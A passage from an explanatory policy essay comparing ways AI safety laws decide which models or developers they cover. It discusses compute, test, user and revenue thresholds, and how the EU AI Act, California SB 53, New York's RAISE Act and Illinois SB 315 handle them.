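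The prediction rests on uncertainty about liability. Encina Advisors repeated a venture capital firm's question about whether researchers' salaries and the cost of data would count towards the $100 million. They would not have, because the bill counted only computing power at cloud prices. It was less clear whether earlier training runs counted. Encina also warned that growing computing power would bring more startups under the law, but the dollar floor would have exempted any startup that spent less than $100 million on training a model, unless it did very expensive fine-tuning of a covered one. Moving to Texas would not have helped much either because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, if a developer decides not to publish a model's weights, startups everywhere go without them.

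None of these figures includes the cost of a delayed or unpublished model, which nobody seems to have estimated and which could easily be larger than the cost of the audits.

Rules about uses also cost money, and ordinary businesses pay more of it directly. Rinehart reports an official estimate that economists made while California was still writing its rules on automated decisions. Each business would spend about $22,000 to $33,000 in the first year, and the total would be $835 million because the rules could apply to tens of thousands of businesses. Rinehart thinks the true cost would be higher. If SB 1047 had covered 15 developers, each would have had to spend about $56 million a year on compliance for the bill to cost as much as the official estimate.

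## What else could decide which AI is covered

Newsom asked for a law that would evaluate "actual risks" regardless of what a model cost to train, but he did not say how the state should choose which companies must do the evaluating. The experts he appointed after the veto addressed that question in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy sorts thresholds into four kinds. A law can be based on the developer's characteristics, such as its staff or revenue, the money or computing used to make the model, the model's test results, or its effect on the public, such as its number of users. By default, the report recommends choosing the measure that matches the law's purpose. If legislators want to spare startups, they can exempt companies with low revenue. If they want to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities, they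 can test for those abilities. By that standard Newsom had a point, since SB 1047 was about dangerous abilities and compute is only an indirect measure of them.

The experts then ask when anyone can know the figure, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. On the last question, they cite research on a New York rule on automated hiring tools. Employers decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them, and most published nothing, so outsiders could not tell who was breaking it. Newsom's own criteria are open to the same problem, because a company would usually be the first to judge whether its software "involves critical decision-making".

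The table applies these questions to the main alternatives and adds who would pay.

| What the law would measure | When anyone knows it | Who pays | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities, through tests | Mostly after training | The developer or a government testing body | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| The risk of serious harm | After training, and again as use changes | The developer and whoever checks its estimate | Dangers that the estimator did not imagine |
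| Number of users | After release | The company that hosts the model, at little cost | Dangerous models that few people use |
| The developer's revenue or research spending | From its accounts or budget | Almost nobody, since companies keep accounts anyway | Dangerous models from small developers |
| Compute, compared with the largest training run so far | Before training, if the largest run is public | The developer, at little cost | Later models that match earlier leaders |

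### Tests and risk estimates

A law could apply to any model that does well enough on a test of, say, finding weaknesses in software. The California experts compare this with the US limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million. But lead is easier to measure. Two laboratories testing the same toy should get about the same answer, whereas there is no agreed test for whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The experts call test-based thresholds promising and ask which tests are trustworthy enough. They suggest learning from the American and British government institutes that test models before release, and from the danger levels that AI companies set in their own safety policies.

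If good tests existed, they would address both of Newsom's complaints better than anything else on the list. The law would cover a small biological model with a dangerous ability but not a large harmless model.

But if a law covers models based on their test scores, developers have a reason not to run the tests. Suppose the law applies to models that score above 60 percent on a test of laboratory skills. A developer that expects its model to score 65 percent would do better not to test it. Dean Ball, who had welcomed the veto, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make this objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They call the incentive perverse because the public depends on these companies for most of what it knows about dangerous models. A legislature can make the test compulsory, but it then needs another threshold to determine which developers must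 run it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect dangerous tendencies to arise during training, when they are hardest to detect. They are open to a rule that covers any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability, though they would write it cautiously. Such a rule works better as a supplement to a compute threshold than as a replacement for it. The law could use the threshold to determine who must test, and also cover a model trained with less compute if there were an alarming result from any source.

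Read literally, Newsom's phrase "actual risks" would require more than testing a model's abilities. Risk also depends on who might misuse the model, how well its safeguards work and how much damage misuse would cause. Suppose one expert thinks that releasing a model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another thinks it adds a 1-in-100 chance. The first expects one extra death a year and the second expects 100. If the law covered models expected to cause more than ten deaths a year, coverage would depend on whose estimate the state used. These numbers are invented, but experts could quite possibly disagree by that much about an event that has never happened.

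### Counting users

The number of users indicates how much could go wrong at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and agencies rely on. If attackers found a way to trick it, systems across the economy could fail, even if the model had no special ability in weapons or hacking. The number of users is arguably a better measure of this kind of danger than compute.

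The number of users is a poor measure of the risk of misuse. A law that covered only models with at least a million users would have exempted Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave that model only to selected organizations.

A company that runs its own model can easily count its customers, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it. The California experts suggest that the websites where people download models could publish download figures. Those figures still wouldn't show how many people use a model, because one download might serve ten thousand people and another might never be used.

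The experts also want to consider the type of use, including hiring, housing, health and criminal justice. Of the measures they discuss, this is the closest to Newsom's three factors. They consider it promising for harms from widespread use, but warn that the developer may not know how its model is used.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the law to companies. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They say the figure is only illustrative. They count five to ten American firms that produce the most advanced systems.

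One advantage is that nobody has to settle what counts as training compute. The two authors list some of the difficulties:

- whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data;
- whether to count a failed run twice if the developer restarts it from an earlier point;
- what to do about a model that keeps learning after release;
- whether a model comes under the law because a covered model discovered the design that let it train so cheaply.

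Each of these questions has several reasonable answers, so two states with the same threshold could disagree about whether a model is covered. A developer whose model is close to the threshold would also have a reason to prefer whichever answer kept the model below it.

The proposed company-based law would also cover large companies' smaller models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less computing to train. The law would also cover GPT-5, even if Epoch AI is right that training it took fewer than 10^26 operations.

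It could also deal with dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

It is less clear whether a company-based law would answer Newsom's complaint about basic functions. Like SB 1047, it would not take into account where a model is used. But Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report at regular intervals, with extra reports for decisions likely to add a lot of capability or risk. A developer that slightly adjusted the model behind a shop's chatbot would then not need to file an extra report. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rest of the law should be, and their examples range from simple disclosure to something like the supervision of nuclear power plants.

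They consider the objection that a company might split its research budget among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. Their answer, which seems right, is that American law already has ways to treat commonly controlled firms as one, and that the split would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier.

They have less of an answer to the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well outside the group. If only a manageable number of other firms had such models, a second company-based law might cover them. If the models spread further, a government might consider restricting who can possess them, but they think this would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They would invest heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack, but admit that they "do not have any very good answer".

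A company-based law is open to the same objection Newsom raised about small models, because it would leave out small companies. The Arc Institute spent a tiny fraction of $1 billion on computing for its biological model Evo 2, so a company-based law would fix the gap for GPT-5 but not the one for biological models.

The California experts had warned against general measures of company size a month earlier. They noted that DeepSeek was a small company with an influential model, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also small by number of employees. A threshold based on staff could miss all four and cover a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version avoids most of this problem because it counts only spending on AI research.

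Tests based on research spending and revenue can also cover different companies. A startup that raised $3 billion, spent half of it on training and sold nothing would meet the research spending threshold but no revenue threshold.

### How many models a fixed threshold covers

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 81 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148. They counted two when they published the forecast in April 2025.

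Epoch AI's forecast from a month later implies about 118 such models at the start of 2029, if the number grows at a steady rate between its figures for 2027 and 2030. That is higher than Kumar and Manning's central figure but well within their range.

Public data for 2026 can't confirm either forecast. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 operations stops in mid-2025, and its numerical estimates put only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, above 10^26. Claude Opus 4 came out after Kumar and Manning's paper, so the two counts must differ on at least one earlier model. Epoch AI also thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so it may not have passed the threshold. Grok 4 is a third model above 10^26, and a summary by Epoch AI that links to its July 2026 polling data still lists it, a year after its release, as the largest known training run.

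Outsiders have identified two or three models, while Epoch AI forecast about 30 by January 2027, or 10 in its conservative scenario. Secrecy probably explains much of the shortfall, because there are no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. There may also be fewer of these models than forecast, since Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have put a lot of computing into experiments and more efficient training methods.

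A legislature can limit the number of models covered by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The largest known run is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. On Epoch AI's estimate, that is just low enough to include GPT-5.

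Under such a rule, a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest training run, which companies prefer to keep secret, to tell whether its own model was covered. One company's wasteful run would also raise the threshold for everyone else.

This threshold would also stop covering models of a given size quite quickly. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, the threshold will reach the size of today's largest run in about 17 months. After that, a developer could use better methods to train a new model as large as Grok 4 and have no obligations under the rule.

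A regulator could instead keep a numerical threshold and update it from time to time. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) support such updates. In their final report, the California experts also say that governments should be able to replace the measure itself, and that compute should not be the only measure.

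### What the EU chose

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line. According to the California experts, the Commission may consider the model's parameters, training data, cost, energy use, test results and reach. More than 10,000 registered business users would count as wide reach, and a large number of ordinary users might too. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model that the threshold has missed.

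This comes closer than any of the American laws to answering Newsom's complaint about small models, because the Commission can act without waiting for new legislation. But a DNA model like Evo 2 is probably not general-purpose, so the tier would not cover it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. A cheap chatbot that was unusually good at virology and mediocre at everything else might not meet that definition, although it could be the kind of small model Newsom feared.

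The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure, and the Act requires it to take account of better algorithms and hardware. But as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, the Act sets no formula for doing so, so the figure stays the same until officials change it. Ansari adds that the threshold excludes the computing a model uses to answer questions.

Developers of smaller general-purpose models still have some duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. For this tier, the setting matters only through the number and kind of users, because the Act's high-risk rules cover particular uses.

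### What California chose

Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run, which settles one common dispute about how to count. It excludes the computing a model uses when it answers.

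SB 53 has no minimum training cost. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about a new model, including its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments, including those for models they use only internally.

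The revenue test was a late addition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed it in July, at $100 million, to avoid burdening smaller startups. It improves on SB 1047's cost floor in one respect, because the floor exempted a cheap model even if a rich company had trained it. At the prices and trend that Heim and Koessler cite, 10^26 operations would cost about $13 million in 2029. A startup that trained a model with that much compute would have to give California a short report and meet a few other basic duties, while a company like OpenAI would have to meet the full set of duties.

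Even with the revenue test, SB 53 is not the law that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted, because a large developer's plan has to cover only its models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If GPT-5 was trained with fewer, as Epoch AI estimates, the law would not cover it, however high OpenAI's revenue is.

SB 53 leaves small models out, but the Legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need additional legislation. For now, the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving these models.

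The July version would have gone a little further by letting the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. If smaller developers, or ones far behind the frontier, came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly, but could not have extended the definition to them without a new law. In the final version, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and can only make recommendations. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are close to the California experts' questions.

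### New York and Illinois

New York briefly had a law that covered some smaller models. The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to models distilled from them, if the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The distillation rule was an attempt to cover cheaper models that acquire dangerous abilities from large ones.

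The Act would have had limited reach over copied models. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, more than Epoch AI estimates for all of Kimi K2.5's training. The Act also applied only to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing, so a small company that copied another developer's model would have had no duties.

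Even this limited rule never took effect. An amendment replaced it and the cost test for models with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law will probably apply to a handful of major companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

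Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315. The Daily Herald says it targets the largest models, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and "massive computing power" behind them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says SB 315 largely tracks the other two laws but adds a yearly independent audit for developers above that revenue. The audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard.

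| Law | What brings a model or developer under it | Does it reach smaller models? | Does deployment affect coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose tier | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes, if the Commission designates them | Yes, through the number of users |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | No | No |
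| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Very large training compute, with audits above $500 million in revenue | Apparently not | Apparently not |

None of the three states used Newsom's factors to decide which models to cover. They kept size as the starting point, and their main change was to give the heavier duties to companies with high revenue. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace these definitions with one based on dangerous capabilities. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would develop that definition with the private sector and keep it up to date. This would be much closer to what Newsom asked for in 2024, but CAISI would first have to find tests that both companies and states trust, and Congress would still have to decide who must take them.
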